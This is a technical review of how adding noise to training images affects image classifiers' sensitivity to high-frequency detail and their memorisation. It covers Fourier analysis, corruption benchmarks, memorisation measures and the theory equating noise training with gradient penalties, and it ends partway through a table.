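# Adding noise to training images: effects on high-frequency sensitivity and on memorisation

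## Background: image frequencies, added noise and memorisation

Noise augmentation adds new random noise to an image's pixels each time a model trains on that image, and leaves the label unchanged. A model may train on a photograph of a dog hundreds of times, with different noise each time but always with the label "dog". Practitioners use the method mainly to make models less sensitive to fine detail. Many also use it to prevent memorisation, on the grounds that a model that never trains on the same pixels twice should be unable to memorise their exact arrangement. Testing these claims requires a precise way to describe fine detail and a definition of memorisation.

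### An image as a sum of waves

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image stacks three such grids. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a grid as a sum of wave patterns: stripes of various widths and directions, each with its own strength. The rewriting loses nothing, because an inverse transform recovers every pixel. *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives the formula for this inverse. For an image $I$ of $M$ by $N$ pixels, it adds up the waves for every $u$ from 0 to $M-1$ and every $v$ from 0 to $N-1$:

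$$I(x,y)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v}F(u,v)\,\exp\big(2\pi j\,(ux/M+vy/N)\big)$$

Here $j$ is the square root of −1, and $F(u,v)$ gives the strength and position of the wave with index $(u,v)$. The image frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes per pixel. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains that this frequency cannot exceed 0.5 in either direction, because a full cycle needs at least two pixels.

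A row of eight pixels is enough to show this. The row below is a mid-grey of 0.5 plus one slow wave and one fast wave of equal height.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave (0.125 cycles per pixel) | +0.10 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Fast wave (0.5 cycles per pixel) | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
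| The row itself | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The slow wave looks like gentle shading, and the fast one alternates between light and dark from pixel to pixel. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour, a crude blur, removes the fast wave entirely and leaves the slow one at about 92% of its height. Broad shapes in a photograph consist mostly of slow waves, while texture and sharp edges also require fast ones.

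Photographs contain far more of the slow kind. Squaring the strength of each wave gives its power, and in natural images power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency: a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a measurement on 12,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels, where the fitted exponent came out close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. (The literature often shortens this to "a 1/f spectrum", and *Beyond Compression* (2026) uses that label for power. Strictly it fits the amplitude, whose square is the power.)

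Independent pixel noise looks quite different in this view. Suppose every pixel receives its own random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. When one computes the expected power of the noise at any frequency, the products of different pixels' noise average to zero, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|N(u,v)|^2 = MN\sigma^2$$

The right-hand side does not contain $u$ or $v$, so the spectrum is flat. *Spectral Visualization Sharpening* (2019) describes the same property for a white-noise image, apart from small random variations. Most cells of the Fourier grid are high-frequency, so most of the noise energy is too. In a 32 by 32 image, the waves with at most 0.125 cycles per pixel in both directions fill 81 of 1,024 cells, so about 92% of the noise energy lies outside them, where photographs have little power. A moderate amount of noise therefore hides texture but leaves shapes recognisable.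 *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) calls Gaussian noise a high-frequency corruption. The term is relative to natural images, which have a smaller share of their energy at high frequencies.

### A second meaning of "frequency"

Machine-learning papers also use "frequency" for a property of the model. Function frequency is how quickly a model's output varies as its input changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call it response frequency in *Frequency Principle*, and define it alongside image frequency so that readers don't confuse the two.

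Two toy classifiers show that image frequency and function frequency can be very different. The first computes only the average brightness of the image and switches its answer between "cat" and "dog" every time that average rises by 0.01. It uses the lowest image frequency, but its function frequency is very high. The second measures the strength of a one-pixel checkerboard pattern and raises its "cat" score slowly and steadily as the pattern gets stronger. Its function frequency is low, even though it depends wholly on the highest image frequency.

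The confusion matters because of spectral bias, or the frequency principle, the well-known finding that neural networks tend to fit low function frequencies first and higher ones later in training. Function frequencies are defined separately from image frequencies, so this finding does not imply that networks learn coarse shapes first and ignore fine detail. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes that misconception as widespread and adds that the image frequencies a model learns first depend on the dataset. There is still an empirical link between the two kinds of frequency. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and found that networks most readily learned functions that vary along the low image frequencies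 common in photographs.

### Kinds of noise, and the training loop

Three kinds of noise recur in the literature:

- Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount to every pixel value. Its standard deviation σ is the noise level. At σ = 0.1, about two thirds of the values move by less than a tenth of the full range.
- Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, replaces a random share of the pixels with black or white and leaves the rest alone.
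- Multiplicative noise scales each pixel value by a random factor centred on one. Black stays black, and bright regions fluctuate the most.

Multiplicative noise drawn separately for each pixel has a flat expected spectrum, like Gaussian noise. Impulse noise also has a flat component, and it slightly reduces contrast because replacing equal numbers of pixels with black and white moves each region's average towards mid-grey.

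Training with any of them adds two lines to an ordinary training program:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Draw new noise for every image and apply it.
3. Clip the results to the range from 0 to 1, so that they remain valid images.
4. Compare the model's predictions on the noisy images with the original labels.
5. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the error, throw the noise away and go on to the next batch.

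At every iteration, Yin and colleagues draw the noise level uniformly between 0 and a maximum σ, so the model also trains on nearly clean images. Their maximum was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, a set of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At 0.4, clipping noticeably changes the noise. White pixels can only get darker and black pixels can only get lighter, so the noise that reaches the model is not quite Gaussian and not quite centred on zero.

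In the 1990s researchers added noise to the inputs of small neural networks to help them generalise from little data, and in 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that weak input noise acts approximately like a penalty on functions that vary too sharply. By the late 2010s adding noise had become routine in computer vision and was also used in security. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the manual of an open-source security library, call Gaussian augmentation a standard technique and list it among the defences against adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to cause an error. Their main version differs from the loop above in that it enlarges the dataset with noisy copies, and the noise in them is fixed unless the user regenerates them. A model could in principle memorise a fixed noisy copy like any other image.

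Current libraries include ready-made noise transforms, but their defaults vary widely. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* uses σ = 0.1 and clips by default, and it draws different noise for each image in a batch. By default, Albumentations, a library of image augmentations, draws σ between 0.2 and 0.44, applies the transform to half of the images, and puts the same noise pattern on all three colour channels. Its salt-and-pepper option replaces between 1% and 6% of pixels. Its multiplicative option by default multiplies the entire image by one factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which changes the brightness but adds no fine grain. A separate setting draws a new factor for each pixel. TorchIO, a library for medical imaging, offers both Gaussian noise and Rician noise, the type typical of MRI scanners. "Trained with noise" can therefore describe quite different treatments, so comparing results between studies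 requires checking their exact settings.

### The common-corruption benchmarks

Most evidence on what noise training does for robustness comes from one family of tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 distortions at five severities each, 75 combinations in all. The distortions fall into four groups:

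| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (the grain of low light), impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The result is ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same idea to smaller images.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of a fixed reference, the 2012 network AlexNet. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

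$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common later network, scored 76.7 and had an error of 23.9% on clean images. Relative mCE first subtracts the clean error, so it measures how much worse a model gets under corruption.

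The mean corruption error (mCE) can overstate how much noise augmentation improves general robustness, because three of the 15 corruptions it averages are themselves noise. ResNet-50's corruption errors on those three were between 80 and 83. If noise training halved them and changed nothing else, the mCE would drop by about eight points. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions for this sort of reason and ask researchers who do it to say so, though they permit other distortions such as uniform noise. The scores for individual corruptions are more informative than the average because they show whether robustness improved beyond noise.

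### Three ways to measure memorisation

Memorisation here means fitting a training example through details specific to it rather than patterns it shares with other examples. No definition is generally accepted. *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions, and noted that many papers use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting. Three measurable versions matter for image classifiers.

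**Fitting random labels.** Shuffling the labels of a training set removes any shared pattern connecting images to labels, so a model can fit the data only by memorising it. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports that a small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, the full network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The networks even fitted images made only of Gaussian noise, and they started converging on these sooner than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart from one another. This result doesn't show how noise augmentation affects memorisation, because each noise image kept the same pixels on every pass, whereas augmentation changes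 them each time.

**The memorisation score.** Random labels reveal what a network is able to do under artificial conditions. Vitaly Feldman proposed a measure for real labels in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th example, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

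The first term is the chance that a model $h$ labels the example correctly after training on the full dataset, and the second is the same chance after training without that example. If the two are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat pictures.

Retraining once for each left-out image would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets and compared how often models trained with and without each example predicted its label correctly. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of atypical images and outliers or labelling mistakes, and removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. So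 some memorisation is useful, and a method that suppresses it may reduce accuracy. The score measures memorisation of the label only, so an image can score high because the network learned one odd detail, without storing anything like its exact pixels.

**Membership inference.** The third test is whether an outsider can tell from a model's behaviour that a given example was in its training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) define this as a game in which a challenger flips a coin to choose between a training example and a fresh one, and the attacker guesses which was presented. The simplest attack guesses "member" when the model's loss (its error on the example) is low. Against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, this attack was right 60% of the time, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss,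 where its guesses should have been most reliable. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure how many members an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate, such as one per thousand non-members. Their likelihood-ratio attack trains many auxiliary models, some with the target example and some without, and checks which group's losses on that example better match the tested model's loss. It found ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-alarm rates. Membership inference remains the standard privacy audit, and *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) also emphasises low false-alarm rates.

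These measures can disagree. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), which also examined noise-trained classifiers, compared several attacks with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100. Attacks that rely on the model's confidence or loss were worse at spotting highly memorised examples than barely memorised ones. This is probably because an unusual image keeps a fairly high loss even after the model has trained on it, while a typical image has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set. The likelihood-ratio attack did track the scores, as expected, since both compare models trained with and without a given example.

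Random-label fitting and the memorisation score can also give different results. Feldman and Zhang discuss earlier work by Arpit and colleagues, who found that regularisation (any technique that restrains fitting) made networks worse at fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Arpit and colleagues concluded that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman and Zhang object that the regularised networks still memorised many of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly, so they could have memorised many individual real examples. The score can also miss memorised duplicates, because when one copy is removed, the other supplies the label. An image that occurs twice in the training set therefore scores near zero even if the model fitted both copies through details that no other image shares.

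## Why image classifiers rely on high-frequency content

An ordinary image classifier uses fine detail that people hardly notice, because that detail helps it predict the label. People recognise most photographs from their broad shapes, so a slight blur barely hinders them. The classifier also relies on the fine detail, which makes it sensitive to high-frequency content, and noise augmentation can reduce this sensitivity.

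### How much the fine detail reveals

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely filtered images. A high-pass filter removes low frequencies and keeps fine detail, while a low-pass filter does the opposite. The high-pass images looked almost blank unless their pixel values were rescaled, but models still labelled more than 50% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Models trained and tested on low-pass images, which looked like blobs of colour, exceeded 30%. The two filters did not remove comparable amounts, so these results don't show that high frequencies are more informative. Across a range of filters, removing low frequencies reduced accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

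A classifier trained on complete images can depend on fine detail, even though it could in principle use only the shapes. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. They then split test images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and gave the network each part separately. They present eight images for which the network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong, even though a person could hardly tell the low-frequency part from the original. They selected these images as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common the effect is. When they split images with a standard denoising method instead of by frequency, they found far fewer such cases, which suggests that the network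 was using more than random noise.

There is nothing mysterious about this behaviour. Training rewards correct labels, and it gives no extra credit for using features that people can see.

### Why that detail is fragile

Fine detail is easy to disrupt because it is faint. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, compare the power of an image with the power of a disturbance at each frequency $r$:

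$$\mathrm{SNR}(r)=\frac{P_{\text{image}}(r)}{P_{\text{disturbance}}(r)}$$

Because Gaussian noise has a flat spectrum, this signal-to-noise ratio falls as steeply as the photograph's power, roughly as $1/r^2$. Luo and colleagues measured a similar decline for salt-and-pepper noise and several kinds of adversarial perturbation, each with a tenth of the image's total energy. A classifier that relies on high frequencies therefore uses the part of the image that these disturbances most easily obscure.

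Yin and colleagues also tested how a preference for one frequency band affects robustness, by training CIFAR-10 networks with a fixed filter in front of them. The low-pass filter removed 799 of the 1,024 cells in the Fourier grid, while the high-pass filter removed 63. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each corruption averaged over its five severities.

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
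|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

The network with the high-pass filter lost 14 points under shot noise but only two under fog, which mostly alters low frequencies. The low-pass filter improved performance under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and contrast changes. Part of its benefit came from filtering the test images too, which removed some of the noise before it reached the network.

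*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis by Luo (2025), studies the same question using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a small change in the input can change the output. Luo trained a small convolutional network on ten versions of CIFAR-10 that kept progressively more of the high frequencies. The estimated constant grew as the training images contained more fine detail. Luo also proves that an integral over function frequencies bounds the constant. That theorem does not by itself cover image frequencies, so the evidence for the link to fine detail is the experiment.

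Another way to examine the preference is to look at a convolutional network's weights. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. The blur in the eight-pixel example applies a smooth kernel, meaning one whose adjacent weights are similar. A kernel that instead takes half the difference between neighbouring pixels keeps all of the fast wave and only about 38% of the slow one. In general, smooth kernels pass on little high-frequency detail.

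Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on adversarial perturbations had smoother first-layer kernels than ordinary networks. They then smoothed the kernels of an ordinary network directly, without retraining it, by adding to each weight a multiple $\rho$ of the sum of its eight neighbours:

$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)}w_{h,k}$$

With $\rho=1$, accuracy under a standard attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy dropped much more, from 85.6% to 63.1%. Some of that drop probably occurred because the later layers received inputs unlike any they had trained on, so it overstates how useful the lost detail was. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels but that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust.

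### A shortcut in a single pixel

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added an extreme shortcut to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They placed one extra pixel near the left border of each image, and its position encoded the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on the training set. When they tested it on images without the extra pixel, the error rate was 73.8%. Guessing among ten digits would give about 90%, so the network had learned only a little about the digits' shapes.

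Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use every informative feature once a few of them predict the label. On this view, the network is both too sensitive to the pixel and not sensitive enough to the digit. A modified loss that pushed a related network to use more of the available information reduced that network's error on images without the pixel from 57% to 35%.

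Yin and colleagues take the example as a model of what happens with real photographs, where labels correlate with many colours, textures and faint patterns. A classifier that uses these correlations does well on test images from the same source but badly when something distorts the patterns. Nobody planted the patterns in ImageNet, though, and many of them are real properties of the objects, such as fur, which helps to distinguish a dog from a truck.

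### Shared detail and example-specific detail

The one-pixel network is brittle, but it hasn't memorised its training images in the sense used here. Thousands of 3s share the same extra pixel, so a network trained without one particular 3 would still label it correctly, and that image's memorisation score would be close to zero.

High-frequency detail can be common to a whole class, like the weave of a fabric or the texture of fur. Such detail is useful on new images, even though noise easily destroys it. Detail that is peculiar to one image, like the exact grain of a photograph, can help a model fit that image's label but is useless for other images. Wang and colleagues also distinguish exploiting high frequencies from overfitting, although they suspect that networks use both kinds of detail to fit shuffled labels.

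Sensitivity to fine detail is not in itself evidence of memorisation, because the detail may be a texture shared by many images. A classifier can also memorise a photograph without using fine detail, since an unusual arrangement of light and dark areas can identify it just as well. If noise augmentation makes a classifier less sensitive to high frequencies, frequency measurements alone cannot show whether it now relies less on shared textures, on the grain of individual images, or on both.

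Comparing accuracy on training images with accuracy on unseen ones helps explain why classifiers rely on high-frequency content. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and Luo reprints the experiment in the thesis. They trained a ResNet-18 on complete images, on a version that kept only the low frequencies of each image, and on a version that kept only the high ones. They replaced the removed band with the same band from a randomly chosen training image. For example, an image labelled "dog" in the high-frequency version might combine the fine detail of a dog with the broad shapes of a truck.

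The network reached high training accuracy with either frequency band. It generalised poorly to validation images when trained on high frequencies alone, but the low-frequency network generalised better and coped better with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. This suggests that the high-frequency network fitted many labels using details specific to single images, though two features of the set-up weaken that interpretation somewhat. If each image kept the same substitute band throughout training, the network could have memorised the substitute instead. STL10 also has only 500 labelled training images per class, compared with well over 1,000 for most ImageNet classes, and a small dataset makes it easier to fit images individually and harder to learn the texture they share.

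Yin and colleagues obtained their 50% on ImageNet with test images, so the models must have learned fine detail that many images of a class share. This result is compatible with the poor generalisation if high frequencies contain both shared detail and detail that does not generalise, and if the balance between them depends on the dataset.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is harder to interpret, though its results look even worse for the idea of shared detail. They trained networks on one frequency band of CIFAR-10 and tested them on complete images. A network trained on all but the very lowest frequencies reached 98.9% accuracy on its training images but only 20.0% on test images, and with stronger filtering it scored about 10%, which is chance. A network trained on only those lowest frequencies scored 61.7% on test images. The test images contained strong low-frequency waves that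 were absent from the high-frequency network's training images, and this mismatch could explain much of its failure even if it had learned useful shared textures. Yin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by filtering the test images in the same way as the training images.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks from the 2010s. Many current systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another through self-attention. *Beyond Compression* cites earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies layer by layer. If so, transformers might rely less on high-frequency content than convolutional networks do.

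In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the spectrum, that was enough for a model to recognise each ImageNet class. They found such frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of complete images of window screens but 94% when only the selected frequencies were kept. The selected frequencies need not be high, but most of the sets corresponded to texture.

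Classes with these shortcuts did better than other classes on ImageNet-C, whose distortions leave much of the texture in place, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which change the texture. The model with the most shortcuts, a compact transformer called CCT, was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%), although the two were about equally accurate on clean images. A set of frequencies can be enough to recognise a class even if the model also uses other information.

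Architecture seems to affect which frequencies matter most. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, gradually removed high frequencies from adversarial images. The damage came mainly from middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and from low and middle frequencies in transformers.

CLIP, a large model that learned to match images with captions, can manage without much of an image's fine detail but is easily misled by changes to it. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed middle and high frequencies from clean ImageNet photographs and found that CLIP's internal description of the images changed little. Yet small, deliberately chosen changes at those same frequencies altered the description strongly. An attack restricted to low frequencies had to change pixels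 by up to 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with a limit of 2/255. Nie and colleagues conclude that CLIP gives middle and high frequencies too much weight in its predictions, which is a broader claim than their filtering result supports.

Models that also generate text can be most vulnerable to noise at frequencies below the highest. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when noise was confined to the frequency bands where each model was best at detecting faint patterns. The noise was equally strong in every band tested.

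Sensitivity to high frequencies persists in large models, but it varies with architecture and training, and on some tasks networks rely too much on low frequencies instead. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which texture matters more than shape, including tissue samples, textiles and ground surfaces, in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. Networks based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, such as background shading, even though higher frequencies predicted the label better. Removing those low frequencies from both training and test images raised ordinary test accuracy by up to 10% and accuracy under fog by up to 40%.

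Pretraining on large datasets helped only in some cases. On ground surfaces, DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, still gained up to 1.5% in accuracy from removing low frequencies. The much larger DINOv3 was stable when Şirin and colleagues removed the first few low frequencies, but CLIP depended on them so heavily that its accuracy dropped sharply. Noise augmentation could make this problem worse in such tasks because it hides the fine patterns that best predict the label and leaves the misleading shading largely intact.

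## How added noise changes what training rewards

Over many passes, a model trained with fresh noise at each pass minimises its average loss over all the noisy copies of each image. The difference between this average and the loss on the clean image determines how the noise affects the model. Researchers can calculate this difference exactly for simple models but only approximate it for deep networks. The approximations explain reduced sensitivity to fine detail much better than they explain any reduction in memorisation.

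### Averaging over noise blurs the loss

Keep the model's weights and the label fixed, and treat the loss $L$ as a function of the image $x$. Averaging over Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\varepsilon)]$$

Adding noise replaces the loss at an image $x$ with a weighted average of the losses at surrounding images, and nearby images get the most weight. Blurring a photograph averages neighbouring pixels in the same way, but here the averaging is over the space of possible images, which has one dimension per pixel value.

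To find out how much the blur weakens each function frequency, consider a single wave in the loss, $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$. The vector $\omega$ gives the wave's direction and its frequency, in radians per unit of pixel value. Noise shifts the wave by $\omega\cdot\varepsilon$, a normally distributed amount with variance $\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2$. Shifts in either direction are equally likely, so on average the wave stays where it is and only loses height:

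$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos(\omega\cdot x+\omega\cdot\varepsilon)]=\exp\!\big(-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2/2\big)\cos(\omega\cdot x)$$

A well-behaved loss is a sum of such waves, so noise multiplies its component at function frequency $\omega$ by $\exp(-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2/2)$. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) connects this operation with the heat kernel, the formula for how heat spreads through a material. Noise smooths the loss in the same way that conduction evens out temperature. The exponential factor is exact at any noise level, provided the noise is Gaussian and unclipped.

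The frequency in this formula is function frequency, not image frequency. The earlier toy classifier uses only the lowest image frequency, average brightness, but its function frequency is high because it switches its answer every time that average rises by 0.01. On a 32 by 32 greyscale image, noise with σ = 0.1 typically shifts the average by only about 0.003, because the noise in 1,024 pixels largely cancels out. This shift still blurs the classifier's loss enough to reduce its main wave to 62% of its original height, and noise with σ = 0.2 reduces it to 15%.

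For squared error, the average splits exactly into two parts. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output, $y$ for the label as a number, and $\bar f(x)$ for the output averaged over the noise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2]=(\bar f(x)-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

So training rewards a model for being right on average over the noisy copies, and also for giving similar outputs on all of them.

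The blur suggests why people expect noise to prevent memorisation. A narrow dip in the loss around the exact pixels of one training image is of little use to the model, because most noisy copies fall outside it. A wide dip works perfectly well, though. Koistinen and Holmström (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, discussed the connection between noise training and kernel regression, a method that predicts by averaging the labels of nearby examples. With squared error and a completely flexible model, the output that minimises the noisy loss at any image $z$ is

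$$f^*(z)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,g_\sigma(z-x_i)}{\sum_i g_\sigma(z-x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the training images and labels, and $g_\sigma$ is the bell curve of the noise.

Suppose two images differ by 0.5 in 100 of their pixel values, so the distance between them is 5. At σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of one image lands closer to the other only if the noise along the line between them exceeds 25 standard deviations. In practice this never happens, so the best possible output around each image is that image's own label, even if the label is wrong. The averaging matters only where the noisy copies of different images overlap. Real networks are not completely flexible, so they may behave differently, but the noisy loss alone does not prevent them from fitting every label individually.

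### The small-noise approximation

When the noise is weak and the output varies smoothly, a simpler description is available. The first step is to approximate the output near $x$ by its first and second derivatives:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\sum_i\varepsilon_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

Next, subtract the label, square the result and average over the noise. The noise in any one pixel averages to zero. The product of the noise in two different pixels also averages to zero, and the square of the noise in one pixel averages to $\sigma^2$. Keeping terms up to $\sigma^2$ leaves

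$$\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2]\approx(f-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2+\sigma^2(f-y)\,\Delta f$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each pixel value, and $\|\nabla f\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of those rates. The Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the output's second derivatives with respect to each pixel value, and measures how the output curves.

The gradient term is an ordinary penalty, since it is never negative and is zero only where the output is flat. The second-derivative term can have either sign. If the output is too high, $f-y$ is positive, and making $\Delta f$ strongly negative can lower the loss. The output then peaks at the clean image and falls towards the correct value on noisy copies. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* that this can encourage very high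 curvature, the opposite of smoothing.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why this term drops out near the minimum. (Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for penalties on the size of a function's derivatives.) Without noise, the function that minimises squared error outputs the average label for each input. Weak noise changes the loss by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$, so it moves the best function away from that average by an amount of the same order. At the new minimum, the average of $f-y$ for a given input is therefore of order $\sigma^2$. The second-derivative term multiplies this by another $\sigma^2$, which makes it of order $\sigma^4$, while the gradient term remains of order $\sigma^2$. To leading order, then, training with noise has the same minimum as training on clean images with the penalty $\sigma^2\|\nabla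 f\|^2$. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second-derivative term. Direct expansion does not produce it, but it makes no difference once the term drops out.)

Bishop assumed plentiful data, a model flexible enough to output the average label everywhere, and training that reaches the global minimum. Under these assumptions, individual errors can be large as long as they cancel out across the labels that occur with the same input. But in a set of photographs, each image usually occurs once with one label, so the errors can't cancel and the model has to fit that label. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) accordingly state that the term vanishes when the model fits its training targets. The simple gradient penalty is therefore most accurate for a model that already fits its training set almost perfectly, and such a model may have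 memorised many of the labels.

*Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) proves a modern version of Bishop's argument for models with enough parameters to fit their data. As the noise shrinks, minimising the noisy loss leads to nearly the same predictions as minimising the clean loss plus a squared-gradient penalty. The theorem supports Bishop's reasoning but doesn't cover noisy images, because it concerns noise on the weights.

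Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class. Bishop repeated the derivation for this loss. For two classes, let $z$ be the score that the model converts into a probability $q=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The penalty then becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,q(1-q)\,\|\nabla z\|^2$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the penalty for the same gradient is about a twenty-fifth as large for the confident model. If a model doubles all its scores, the squared gradient quadruples, but for confident predictions $q(1-q)$ shrinks by more than a factor of four. The noise therefore favours models whose scores are far from the decision boundary relative to how much the noise moves them, and doesn't force the scores to be flat in absolute terms.

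Rifai and colleagues compared noise with an explicit gradient penalty. They trained small networks on the MNIST digits and got their best results with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The plain network had a test error of 1.82%. Noise lowered this to 1.33% and the gradient penalty to 1.31%, and on a second set of digits both methods had an error of 4.85%. Combining them lowered the MNIST error further, to 1.19%, so the two methods probably aren't fully interchangeable.

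### Where the approximation fails

The small-noise expansion is accurate only if the output changes little over the distance that the noise covers. To illustrate the error when this fails, let the output for a one-pixel image be $\sin(\omega x)$, and suppose that the model fits the label exactly at the clean input. The table compares the exact noisy loss with the expansion where the wave is steepest and at its peak.

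| σω | Steepest point, exact | Steepest point, approximate | Peak, exact | Peak, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0 |
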